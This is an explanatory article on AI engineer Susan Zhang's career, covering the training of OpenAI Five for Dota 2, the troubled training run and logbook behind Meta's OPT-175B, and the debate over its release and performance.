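# Susan Zhang's Career: OpenAI Five, OPT-175B and Later Work

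## Education, early engineering work and OpenAI Five

Susan Zhang is an AI research engineer known for her work on training very large neural networks. She helped build OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. She was also first author of the paper on OPT-175B, a large language model that Meta released in 2022 with its code and a day-by-day record of its training. She later worked at Google DeepMind, and she comments on the AI industry on X as @suchenzang.

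Zhang earned her undergraduate degree in mathematics at Princeton University and worked on quantum computing at Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to *Susan Zhang*, a Computer History Museum speaker biography. The biography gives no dates for either.

Zhang came to AI from data engineering. At Unity Technologies, which makes software for building video games, she built large-scale systems for storing and processing data. She then moved to OpenAI, and two research papers from December 2019 list her OpenAI address. After that she designed photonic chips, which handle data with light instead of electric current, at Luminous Computing. By March 2022 she was at Meta. The order of the first three jobs is inferred from a biography that Fu (2023) sent out before Zhang's talk at Stanford, in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*. It lists Luminous, then OpenAI, then Unity, evidently with the latest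 first.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters. Training finds good values for them, which engineers call weights. The final version of OpenAI Five had about 159 million parameters. It took in a description of the game at one moment and produced a probability for each action a player could take next.

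Training goes in small steps. At each step, the software computes the loss, a measure of the network's error, and works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce it. Then it adjusts all the parameters accordingly. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustments. Training is slow if the rate is too low, but a rate that is too high makes the steps overshoot and can destroy what the network has already learned. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition on huge grids of numbers, which suits GPUs, chips that do many such calculations at once. A big training run uses hundreds or thousands of them. Engineers periodically save a copy of the whole model, called a checkpoint, so that they can go back to it after a crash or a bad decision.

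OpenAI used reinforcement learning for Dota 2 because nobody has a record of the correct moves, as there is for tasks such as naming the animal in a photograph. The system plays and receives a reward when things go well, and training reduces a loss designed to make the rewarded actions more likely. In *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told the audience before the match against the champions, "We didn't code in how to play Dota."

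### The game and the training system

In Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains why the game is hard for a machine. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose an action every fourth frame, so it made some 20,000 decisions per game, compared with usually 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. OpenAI Five also typically had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions to choose from at each step, compared with around 35 in chess.

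OpenAI also simplified the task. Its system could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the team removed the items that let one player control several units at once. Hand-written rules determined which items a hero bought. The network received the state of the game as lists of about 16,000 numbers, which spared it much of the work humans do when they look at a screen and click around to find the same information. Berner and colleagues doubt that this difference biased the comparison with human players much.

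Five copies of the same network each controlled one hero. They learned by self-play. In 80% of the training games the latest version played against itself, and in the rest it played older versions. The goal was to win, but OpenAI also rewarded smaller things such as collecting resources, and subtracted whatever the opposing side had earned. These extra rewards were important for getting the training to work.

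Training worked as a loop. CPUs, numbering between 80,000 and 172,800 over the course of the project, ran the games and sent the state of each game to a pool of GPUs, which ran the network and returned an action. After every 256 actions, or 34 seconds of play, the CPUs sent their records to a second pool of 480 to 1,536 GPUs, which calculated updates to the model's parameters. Every 32 steps, the second pool published a new version of the model to a central store, and the first pool fetched it from there.

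The 34 seconds matter because training on old data slows learning. Early in the project, the game machines sent no data until a whole game had finished. By then the data could be several hours old and the model thousands of training steps ahead, and updates from such data were often useless or harmful. In later small-scale tests, data only about eight versions out of date, a matter of minutes, still slowed learning significantly. Using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning. A large part of the engineering problem was therefore keeping two large groups of machines in step for months.

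### Surgery

The training run started on June 30, 2018 and lasted ten months. During that time, Valve, the company behind Dota 2, released new versions of the game, and the OpenAI team added heroes and items and gave the network new information. Many of these changes altered the shape of the network. The usual response is to restart training from scratch, but doing so every two weeks was not feasible for the team.

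Instead, the engineers modified the trained model, a process they called surgery. They wanted a new network of a different shape that played exactly as the old one did. For example, a layer might compute y = Wx, where x is the list of inputs and W is a grid of parameters. To add new inputs x′, the engineers can extend the grid with zeros, so that the layer computes y = Wx + 0·x′ and its output stays the same. Training then changes the zeros if the new inputs turn out to be useful.

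A messier operation came in August 2018, when the team doubled the size of the network's memory, the part that carries information from one moment to the next. This raised the parameter count from about 44 million to 157 million. The new units could not all start at zero, because the memory feeds back into itself and they would have received identical updates and never come to differ. Random numbers of the normal size would have disrupted the play, so the team used smaller ones, finding by trial the largest size that did not noticeably lower the system's skill.

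After an operation, the team set the learning rate to zero for the first several hours, so that games continued to produce data but the parameters did not change while the rest of the system settled. The team also phased in new game features gradually, starting at 0% of the training games. It had learned to do this from the "buyback" action, which lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. When the team simply handed this decision to the network, the network handled it worse than the hand-written rule had, and the whole strategy began to adapt to a game in which everyone misused buyback.

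The team also changed the learning rate and other settings during the run. It had no spare computing power to test these changes separately, so it tried them on the main run, kept the ones that worked and reversed the rest. Zhang's team at Meta later changed settings in the middle of the OPT-175B run too.

### The matches and the Rerun experiment

OpenAI (2018) announced in June 2018 that OpenAI Five had started to beat amateur teams. That August, it lost its matches at The International, the game's world championship. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in a best-of-three match, becoming the first AI system to beat the world champions at an esport.

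OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement since August to eight times as much training compute, most of it from training for longer. By the company's count, the system had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself. The researchers needed scale rather than the new algorithms they had first expected to need, and achieving it took up most of their research effort.

A match against one team is little evidence of whether other people could find a way to beat OpenAI Five, so OpenAI let the public play it from April 18 to 21. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), losing to 29 teams. Its wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. Without those games, its record was still 4,075 to 42, or about 99%.

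Berner and colleagues estimate that the run had used 770 petaflop/s-days of compute by the time of the OG match. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day, so the total is roughly 6.7 × 10²² calculations. The estimate covers only the GPUs that updated the model, which made up about 30% of the spending, and excludes training that the team discarded. They advise taking the number "with a large grain of salt".

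To find out whether surgery had been worth it, part of the team trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch, starting on May 18, 2019, with the final version of the game, the network and the code. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five. When the team stopped training, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

If each of twenty surgeries had required a new two-month run, the project would have taken 40 months instead of ten. Berner and colleagues call this comparison naive, since they would have made fewer changes in that case. The count of twenty is also loose, as their own list of successful surgeries and major changes has fifteen entries after the start. Surgery probably did save time, but less than the comparison suggests. Rerun also became the stronger player, while the original model had levelled off after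 its many surgeries, so surgery seems to have done lasting harm. But the team could not have done Rerun first, because its settings and code came from what they had learned in the previous ten months.

### Zhang's part in the project

The main paper lists its 25 authors alphabetically, so Zhang's place at the end does not indicate how much she contributed. The contribution statement credits her and 13 others with having "developed and trained OpenAI Five", which included surgery, the tools for large-scale training, the move to five-a-side play, and the matches against humans. Other people set the research direction, built the earlier one-against-one system, wrote the paper and ran Rerun. Zhang describes herself as having developed one of the largest reinforcement learning systems at OpenAI, which is fair as a description of shared work. The contribution statement does not divide the work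 among the 14 any further.

Two shorter papers from December 2019 show Zhang's own work more clearly, because both mark her and Jonathan Raiman as equal contributors. *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (Raiman, Zhang and Dennison, 2019) gives two ways to automate the most laborious part of surgery, working out which parameters a change affects. Engineers had previously done this by hand and with rules of thumb. The first method feeds the network an input that is zero everywhere except in one place and checks which parameters receive a non-zero update. The second runs a copy of the network in which true-or-false flags replace the arithmetic and record which inputs have interacted with which parameters. Using the results of either method, the software compares the old network with the new one, copies the parameters that still fit and marks the rest to be reinitialized.

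Raiman and colleagues tested both methods on the model that had played OG, by adding 12 new pieces of information about each hero. Both methods found every connection and carried over 98.68% of the parameters. The version with flags took about 38 seconds on an ordinary computer and the other about 15 minutes. The first method was also fragile, finding only 49% of the connections with random starting values alone. This is solid evidence that the bookkeeping can be automated, but the test covered only one change and did not measure how well the model trains after the transfer. They name that as a problem for future work. They also thank their colleagues Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor for their work on surgery with the first method, so the idea was not Zhang's and Raiman's alone.

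The other paper, *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019), examines what the network had learned. OpenAI had given it no explicit means of planning, yet it seemed to pursue goals over minutes. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski trained small additional networks to predict future events from OpenAI Five's memory, such as which enemy building a hero would help destroy. In the first game against OG, these networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to bring them down. In the second game, they predicted an attack on another tower, then dropped the prediction when an enemy hero came to defend it.

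Raiman and colleagues take this as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The memory clearly held information about the near future, but it may not have held a plan, since detailed enough information about the present would also make it possible to guess which tower was likely to fall next. Altering the memory and checking whether the attack changed would have come closer to settling the question.

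On March 18, 2022, Zhang and David Farhi, another of the fourteen, spoke at the Computer History Museum in California after a screening of *Artificial Gamer*, a documentary about the project. According to the museum's *Playing Games With AI* (2022), Zhang remembered the work as much more chaotic than it appears in the film. On the day of the final she found a bug and was trying to fix it until the last second. She recalled a whiteboard listing all the pieces of code the team had to join back together, which they called "the merge of doom", and said that nine times out of ten things did not work. Farhi said they had worried about whether the system would run without crashing, let alone win. Zhang said of AI research in general, "We're still just confused," and warned that it is easy to think the field is further along than it is.

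## How OPT-175B was trained

At Meta, Zhang moved from game-playing AI to large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. GPT-3, which OpenAI built in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 1,100 times as many as OpenAI Five. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through a paid service, and Meta wanted a model of the same size that researchers could study directly.

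Zhang described the assignment in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in December 2022. Teague (2022) reports in unofficial minutes, in *Has It Trained Yet?*, that five engineers had three months, about 1,000 GPUs and 300 million training tokens. The token count is a slip, since *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the model, gives a schedule of 300 billion.

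### How long the run should have taken

The engineers calculated early on that they needed about 33 days of continuous training. For each token, the software does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Another two come from a way of saving memory, in which the software throws away most of the intermediate results of the prediction and computes them again when it needs them. That makes eight:

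8 × (175 × 10⁹ parameters) × (300 × 10⁹ tokens) = 4.2 × 10²³ operations

992 GPUs × (147 × 10¹² operations per second) ≈ 1.46 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

(4.2 × 10²³) ÷ (1.46 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days

Training OPT-175B took about six times the compute estimated for OpenAI Five. Each step covered about two million tokens, so the run needed around 150,000 steps. Each step took 19 seconds.

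This calculation uses an optimistic speed, since 147 trillion operations per second is the most that Zhang and colleagues say they reached. That is about 47% of the theoretical maximum of the chip, Nvidia's A100. It was good for the time, roughly 17% above what Nvidia's own researchers had published for similar hardware, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022).

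Training ran from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, which is 63 days counting both ends. Zhang has said it took 56 days. Her figure probably leaves out the first full-scale attempt, run 11, which the team abandoned. Fifty-six days before January 6 is November 11, a plausible start date for run 12, which replaced run 11.

The 33 days of useful work made up just over half of the longer period, or about 60% of the shorter one. The GPUs were probably busy for longer, because they also did work that the team later discarded. Zhang and colleagues estimate that smaller test runs, the other models in the series and downtime roughly doubled the total cost.

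*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that uses OPT-175B as its main example, quotes a warning in the team's records that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If that was the price of the whole 1,024-GPU cluster, 33 days of uninterrupted training would have cost about $2 million, and 63 days about $3.8 million.

### The logbook and the false starts

Those records are the logbook, a shared document in which the engineers on duty wrote down what had gone wrong and what they had done about it, with the newest entries at the top. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on the forum of the teaching group fast.ai, describes it as 114 pages covering months of round-the-clock work by nine people. The team also had automatic graphs of the loss and other measurements, but only the written entries explain why the engineers made each change.

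Before using the whole cluster, the team tested its code and data on smaller models, in what it called "kitchen-sink" runs. These turned up serious problems with the data. Some parts of the Pile, a public collection of text, caused sudden spikes in the gradients of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so the team left them out. (A gradient is the list of numbers, one for each parameter, that tells the software which way to adjust it and how strongly.)

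The engineers made about ten false starts in the first month of training at full size. They began with settings from another project in their lab, then tried weaker weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at every step), and then moved towards the settings OpenAI had published for GPT-3. They often went back to an earlier configuration when a change didn't help.

Some of this effort was wasted because of a bug in the code for tensor parallelism. The model was too big for one GPU. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone took up 350 gigabytes, and each GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory. Tensor parallelism splits each large grid of parameters across several GPUs, which each do part of a multiplication and then combine their results. The team used it together with fully sharded data parallelism, which spreads the parameters and associated bookkeeping across the cluster and collects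 the pieces for each layer when a GPU needs them.

A mistake in the slicing or combining may not crash the run. Training can continue with slightly wrong arithmetic and a model that learns badly, which is easy to mistake for a poor choice of learning rate. An engineer comparing settings at the time will draw the wrong conclusions. The problem also occurs outside Meta. In the abstract for a later lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall lists things that published papers leave out, including a tensor-parallelism bug that quietly spoils a run for days.

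### Run 11 and run 12

Run 11 was the first real attempt at the full model, using the team's best guesses after a month of trials. The team soon had to stop and restart it several times. Teague's minutes mention several changes around this time, including a new formula from the literature that the engineers hoped would make training more stable. They also changed how the model represents each token's position, from a fixed mathematical pattern to numbers it learns.

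The team also changed the activation function, a simple operation that the network applies between multiplications. They replaced GeLU, a smooth curve, with ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The finished paper states that all the models use ReLU but doesn't mention the switch.

After live monitoring showed major problems with run 11, the team ended it and started the run 12 series, which produced OPT-175B. The series was a long chain of restarts with changing settings, and the engineers gave each restart its own label. One logbook entry reads "Node down - requeue for 12.52a" (a node is a host), which suggests that the series had passed its fiftieth variation by then.

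The learning rate was supposed to rise over the first 2,000 steps to a peak of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and then fall slowly to a tenth of that. This peak was fairly aggressive, since larger models in the rest of the series generally got lower rates, and the 66-billion-parameter model's rate peaked at only 0.8 × 10⁻⁴. Zhang told the NeurIPS audience that the 66-billion model was even less stable than OPT-175B, so the higher rate may not explain OPT-175B's trouble.

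### Why the loss scale mattered

Many of the instabilities involved 16-bit arithmetic. 16-bit numbers take half the memory of ordinary 32-bit ones, and GPUs process them much faster. However, FP16, the format the team used, cannot hold numbers above 65,504 and rounds those smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. Gradients are often that small, and training stops adjusting a parameter whose gradient becomes zero.

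The standard remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number, the loss scale, before calculating the gradients. This multiplies all the gradients by the same factor, which the software divides out before updating the parameters. For example, FP16 would round a gradient of 10⁻⁸ to zero, but with a loss scale of 65,536 it becomes about 0.0007, which FP16 can store.

The software adjusts the scale during training. If a scaled gradient is too large to store, the software skips that step and lowers the scale, usually by half. After enough steps without an overflow, it raises the scale again. An occasional cut is normal and harmless. If the scale keeps falling, the gradients are still overflowing even though they are being amplified less. Below 1, the software is shrinking the gradients so they can be stored. If the scale approaches zero, the software is skipping many steps in a row and the model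 has nearly stopped learning.

Zhang and colleagues noticed that when the loss diverged, the loss scale tended to collapse and the activation norm of the last layer, which measures the overall size of its outputs, tended to spike. This correlation does not establish whether the growing outputs caused the divergence or whether both had another cause, but it helped the engineers choose where to restart. They looked for a checkpoint at which the loss scale was still at least 1 and after which the activation norm would fall instead of growing without limit.

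### Responses to divergence

The team's main fix was to return to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate, which let training recover. As a result, their graph of the learning rate shows a series of drops and adjustments instead of the planned smooth decline. The changes also clearly affected how well the model predicted text it had not trained on.

Early in the run, the team also tightened gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit down to that limit. They lowered the limit from 1.0 to 0.3, so a gradient of length 3 would shrink to a tenth of its size instead of a third, and a single unusual batch of text would have less effect on the model. Zhang and colleagues say this helped with stability.

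In a less successful experiment, the team switched from its usual optimizer, AdamW, to plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). AdamW uses a history of each parameter's gradients to size its steps, whereas SGD keeps no such history and applies the same learning rate to every parameter. Progress soon levelled off, and the team went back to AdamW. The minutes of Zhang's talk describe this as a "side quest" with an approximation of SGD, so it is weak evidence about how well SGD itself would have done.

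Resetting the loss scale by hand helped training recover from some divergences but not others, perhaps because the low scale was sometimes a symptom rather than the cause. Moving to a newer version of Megatron, Nvidia's software for training large models, slowed the growth of the activation norm and made training faster.

Google had similar trouble with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model. Aakanksha Chowdhery, who led its training, told the same NeurIPS workshop that spikes in the loss seemed to coincide with particular batches of data. Her team restarted from a point before the spike and skipped a few batches. This changes only the data, whereas the OPT team usually lowered the learning rate as well as restarting from an earlier point. The lower rate probably helped, but without a parallel run at the old rate, nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from it.

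### Hardware failures

Hardware failures were the other big source of interruptions. All the GPUs work on the same step and exchange results, so one bad host can stop the whole run. Over two months, these failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts, and the team took more than 100 hosts out of service. In a manual restart, the engineers paused training, ran diagnostics to find the faulty hosts, isolated them and resumed from the last checkpoint.

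Zhang and colleagues estimate that there were also 70 or more automatic restarts, based on the difference between the number of hosts removed and the number of manual restarts. This rough estimate assumes that a restart usually meant removing one host. Adding the manual restarts gives about 105 interruptions, or nearly two a day.

Individual machines did not fail very often. If each host held eight GPUs, as is usual, the run used 124 hosts, and 105 failures in 60 days is about one failure per host every 70 days. But the job needed all 124 hosts at once, so a failure stopped it roughly every 14 hours.

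The team learned to keep some GPUs in reserve, which probably explains why the run used 992 out of 1,024. In a Hacker News discussion of the logbook, one reader highlighted an entry about the cloud provider, which had "fat fingered and deleted our entire cluster" while trying to replace the spare hosts. Other readers noticed how often the team had changed methods mid-run, and one pointed to the OpenAI Five paper as an earlier account of the same practice.

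Later projects automated much more of this work. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 newer GPUs, it had 419 failures in 54 days, or one every three hours. Per GPU, that is around a quarter of the OPT-175B failure rate, if the two counts are comparable. Software handled 99% of the recoveries. The OPT engineers, by contrast, spent large parts of the day watching graphs and decided as they went whether to pause the run, lower the learning rate or replace a host.

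### Zhang's role

Zhang was one of the leading people on OPT-175B, though she was not in sole charge. She is the first of the paper's 19 authors, and the paper lists her, Stephen Roller and Naman Goyal as equal contributors. She is also the first of the three writers named on Meta's announcement, ahead of Mona Diab and Luke Zettlemoyer. The announcement lists nine other team members, starting with Roller and Goyal.

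Zhang also worked on the engineering. The documentation for Metaseq, the code that trained the model, lists her as one of six code owners, the people responsible for maintaining it, along with Roller, Goyal, Punit Singh Koura, Moya Chen and Kurt Shuster. None of this attributes particular fixes to her. The reported team sizes differ partly because they count different groups. Five engineers received the assignment, the logbook covers the work of nine people, and the author list includes people who worked on the data, the testing and the paper.

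Zhang became the main person to speak publicly about the project. She gave talks about it at industry events and at NeurIPS, and spoke at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon in the spring of 2023. The most accurate short description of her role is probably "one of three lead contributors."

### What she took from it

In her talks, Zhang is fairly blunt about how unscientific the process was. According to Teague, the team had no formal system for running experiments and settled most questions by debate. In the abstract for her Stanford talk, which Fu circulated, Zhang warned that the experimentation would look "rather haphazard" because there was too little computing time to test every choice. A proper test would have meant changing one setting at a time and retraining the model for each change, and a single extra run at this size would have occupied the entire cluster for another month.

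The team caught the bad data in small training runs, but could not use them to predict whether run 11 would remain stable. At NeurIPS, Zhang said that the problems that came with scale had been the hardest part of the project, and many of them were difficult to reproduce on smaller models. The engineers also lacked access to some of the hardware and software their code ran on. The abstract of another of her talks, for the engineering conference @Scale, lists as topics the limits of applying small-model results to larger models, hardware failures, and numerical problems that appear partway through training.

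Zhang was also surprised that the best settings seemed to differ between the A100 and the V100, Nvidia's previous generation of chip. This is another reason to be careful about copying another team's training recipe, which the OPT team had tried to do with GPT-3's.

Her most specific regret was that the team didn't use bfloat16, another 16-bit format, which Teague's minutes attribute to an oversight. Bfloat16 sacrifices some precision to cover roughly the same range as 32-bit numbers, up to about 3 × 10³⁸, so gradients rarely overflow and loss scaling is normally unnecessary. The A100 supports it but the older V100 does not, so habits from the V100 may have contributed to the oversight. Using bfloat16 would have prevented the loss scale from collapsing, but perhaps not the divergences, because an activation norm that grows without limit causes problems in any format. Teague recorded the difference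 between the two formats as a question still open after the talk.

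## What Meta released with OPT-175B and how it was received

Meta announced OPT-175B on May 3, 2022, together with smaller models trained on the same data. Anyone could download the first seven smaller models, which had 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and a 66-billion-parameter model followed. People had to apply for the weights of OPT-175B itself. Meta accepted researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry labs. It turned away military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data, according to *GPT-Free*, a news article on the release.

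All the models, including the small ones, came with a license that banned commercial use. Meta also published the Metaseq code and the logbook, but not the training text, which contained about 180 billion tokens from five public collections. The paper describes how the team filtered this text, so outsiders could assemble a similar dataset but not an exact copy.

Metaseq could run OPT-175B on 16 V100 GPUs, a small fraction of what training required but still more than most university groups owned. Maarten Sap of the Allen Institute for AI wanted to use the model but said that "few research labs actually have the infrastructure" to run it.

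The paper's contribution list names Zhang alone under initial planning. It also credits her and Christopher Dewan with preparing the code for release, and her and Mona Diab with "responsible AI conduct". She therefore had a large part in the release as well as the training.

### Uptake and first reactions

By July 26, 2022, Meta had received more than 4,500 requests for OPT-175B and had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry labs. Zhang gave these figures in Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022). They can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate, since several people at one university could each have applied.

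Meta checked every access request by hand. It gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used a university or lab email address and described their plans in detail, which must have made access harder for independent researchers. Applicants planned to use the model for protein design, text compression, content moderation and the study of bias in survey interviews, though these plans are poor evidence of how useful it was.

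Most early comment was favorable. Emily Bender, a linguist who often criticizes how companies build language models, told MIT Technology Review, "I applaud the transparency here." The article, which Martin reposted as *Meta has built a massive new language AI*, also quotes Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, who called the release "a great move". Hugging Face was behind BigScience, a project in which more than 1,000 volunteers were building an open model of about the same size.

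Connor Leahy, a founder of the open research group EleutherAI, was more reserved. He told IEEE Spectrum that the logbook was "unprecedented (to my knowledge)", but that a non-commercial model available only on request "falls short of truly open", according to BINUS University's 2022 repost of the article, *Meta's Challenge to OpenAI*. Sameer Singh, a language model researcher, said in UC Irvine's *ICS News Archive* that the notes on the process might be more useful than the model.

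### The case for disclosure

Zhang and colleagues argue that outsiders should be able to study a model's risks before companies build products on it. Someone using a paid service can send text and read the answers, but cannot examine or retrain the model. Without that access, only the few companies that can afford to train such a model can properly investigate its faults. The license fits this argument, since the team thought the technology "premature for commercial deployment" and wanted its limits studied first. The team released the smaller models so that researchers could check how a fault changes with size.

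Zhang and colleagues published the logbook to account for the whole development process, including the human work needed when the machines or the training became unstable. They think papers usually leave out improvised decisions because teams can rarely afford to test them. Publishing these decisions would let other teams improve on them.

They also say that sharing a trained model saves energy because other groups don't have to train their own. This is reasonable, though OPT-175B was itself largely a repeat of GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had kept private.

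### The carbon estimate

Zhang and colleagues estimate that OPT-175B caused emissions equivalent to 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with an estimated 500 tons for GPT-3 and 380 for Gopher, a large model from DeepMind. Meta based its statement that OPT-175B had one-seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint on these estimates (75 ÷ 500 = 0.15).

The team estimated that test runs and other extras roughly doubled the total, which would put emissions at about 150 tons. In its announcement, Meta AI criticized other labs for leaving experiments out of their reported emissions, saying experiments could take ten times the resources of the final run. The one-seventh figure also leaves them out.

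The comparison is also a weak measure of good engineering. In its announcement, Meta credited the team's software for the saving, but Zhang and colleagues also credit newer chips in the paper. Emissions also depend on the source of the electricity. At the A100's rated maximum of 400 watts, 992 GPUs running for 33 days would use about 314 megawatt-hours. Emitting 75 tons for that much electricity works out to about 0.24 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which suggests a fairly clean supply. Including power for cooling and the rest of the machines would lower that figure further. BigScience (2022) trained its model on a supercomputer that ran mostly on nuclear power, so a similar amount of computing there should have caused much lower emissions. Zhang and colleagues warn that labs have no standard way of counting emissions.

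### The concern about releasing weights

Two weeks after the release, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) described the control a developer gives up by sharing a model's weights. With a paid or hosted service, the developer can monitor how people use the model and cut off anyone who misuses it. People who have the weights can run the model on their own machines, even in ways the license forbids, and the developer can't recall copies they have already downloaded.

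Liang and colleagues thought it essential that outside researchers study models like OPT-175B, because no single organization can foresee every use of them. They did not object to OPT-175B in particular, but they did not want each developer to set its own policy, since one bad release could harm many people and nobody knew what the next models would be able to do. They proposed a review board. A researcher would submit a proposal of two or three pages, and at least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would assess it. The developer would make the final decision, but the wider community would be able to see any departure from the board's advice. As a compromise, they also suggested letting researchers work with the weights on machines that the developer controls.

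Liang and colleagues thank Zhang for her feedback, and the OPT paper thanks Liang and Bommasani for discussions about responsible release.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) had already responded to this kind of concern in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, the paper on EleutherAI's own model. They argue that keeping weights private is not enough to prevent misuse and mostly stops outside researchers from studying the models. They also consider small models a poor substitute because some abilities appear only above a certain size.

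This reply answers part of the concern. OPT-175B probably added little immediate danger, since it was hard to run and OpenAI already sold access to GPT-3. Meta's screening gave it only partial control, since anyone could copy the smaller models. But the reply is weaker for a model well ahead of everything available, and it offers no way to undo a release that turns out badly. The disagreement continued in July 2023, when Meta released Llama 2. Fortune (2023) reported much the same arguments on each side and counted OpenAI among the critics.

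### How good the model was

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tests. In the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contains no worked examples, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tests. Its average was also close to GPT-3's across 14 tests, excluding two that each seemed to favor one family of models.

The few-shot results, where the prompt includes several worked examples, were weaker. Zhang and colleagues describe the averages as similar in the text, but in the caption for the graph of the same results they write that OPT "lags behind GPT-3 models". They suspect that their test setup differed from OpenAI's, and on one reading test they could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even with OpenAI's own service.

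They also ran tests of bias and hate speech on Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to customers.

| Test | Davinci | OPT-175B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing hate speech, no examples | 0.628 | 0.667 | Higher |
| Recognizing hate speech, several examples and three possible answers | 0.672 | 0.812 | Higher |
| CrowS-Pairs, preference for stereotyped sentences | 67.2 | 69.5 | Lower |
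| StereoSet, language ability and stereotyping combined | 60.8 | 60.0 | Higher |

OPT-175B was better than OpenAI's Davinci at recognizing hate speech, but it produced toxic text more often than Davinci or Google's PaLM. The team measured toxicity by having the model continue each of 10,000 sentence openings 25 times. Zhang and colleagues think both results come from the large amount of unmoderated Reddit discussion in the training data. They note that OpenAI may have added safety controls to Davinci, in which case the comparison isn't quite between two raw models. They had chosen not to reduce toxicity in OPT-175B because their main aim was to replicate GPT-3.

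OPT-175B did about as well on a test of casual conversation as BlenderBot 1, a chatbot that Meta had trained for such conversations. The team suspected benchmark contamination, meaning that the test questions or close copies of them were in the training data. They searched the data for the first conversation in the test and did not find it. They then used a hidden, unpublished version of the test, and the score hardly changed. The hidden test is stronger evidence against contamination, since a search for one conversation could easily miss others. Zhang later criticized other developers' benchmark scores on similar grounds.

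When given an instruction, OPT-175B tended to write a dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It also got stuck in loops and stated falsehoods. In one of the paper's examples, it multiplied 12 by 9 and got 102. Zhang and her colleagues mention that models of this type may have had too little training text for their size. Meta trained OPT-175B on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

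A study on how GPT-3-like models spread originally classed OPT-175B as a successful replication of GPT-3. After readers said that people who used the models found OPT much worse, the author replied that, starting again, they would probably not class it that way. The change was based mostly on impressions from conversations and social media. One reader pointed out that the GPT-3 of 2022 was very different from the 2020 original, so some users may have been comparing OPT with an improved version. The test scores support a more limited conclusion, that OPT-175B was close to the original GPT-3 when the prompt contained no examples and probably somewhat worse when it did.

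### Whether it was the first release of its kind

Zhang has since presented OPT-175B as an industry first because of what the release included. Meta originally made the narrower claim that no earlier release of a language system this size had included both the trained models and the code to train and use them. The abstract of Zhang's @Scale talk describes OPT-175B only as the first 175-billion-parameter language model publicly available for research.

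OPT-175B was about nine times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI had released in February 2022. Black and colleagues published the smaller model's weights under a permissive license, along with the code and a checkpoint for every 1,000 of its 150,000 training steps. The training data, the Pile, was already public. In most respects this release was more open than Meta's, and it required no application form.

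The logbook had predecessors too. In September 2021, before Meta's full-size training had started, BigScience uploaded records from a 104-billion-parameter test model (*tr8-104B-logs*, 2021). BigScience also kept written chronicles of its main experiments and let the public follow its logs, which were updated hourly, according to a copy of its project page on Ecosyste.ms. Its 176-billion-parameter run began on March 11, 2022, and *tr11-176B-logs* (2022) include uploads from that day.

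That run was still going when Meta released OPT-175B. *BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) describes the finished model, which also has open weights. Meta was therefore the first to give outside researchers the weights of a model this large, and probably the first big company to publish a day-by-day training log with one. It was not the first to release open weights and code, or to publish a training record. Zhang's broader claim is fair if "industry" means large companies, since EleutherAI and BigScience were mainly research collaborations. Her paper cites both projects.

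### Later training records

Few developers followed with logs of their own. A list of public training logbooks in ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) has only six entries for 2021 to 2023. Two are from BigScience, and the other four cover OPT-175B, the Chinese model GLM-130B, a Hugging Face model that handles images, and Bloomberg's financial model, the last in a section of a paper. The list may be incomplete, as it includes a request for readers to send in others.

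A company can release a model's weights without saying much about how it trained the model. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released its Inkling model with a short model card and even shorter documentation of the training data. The software developer Simon Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the data documentation.

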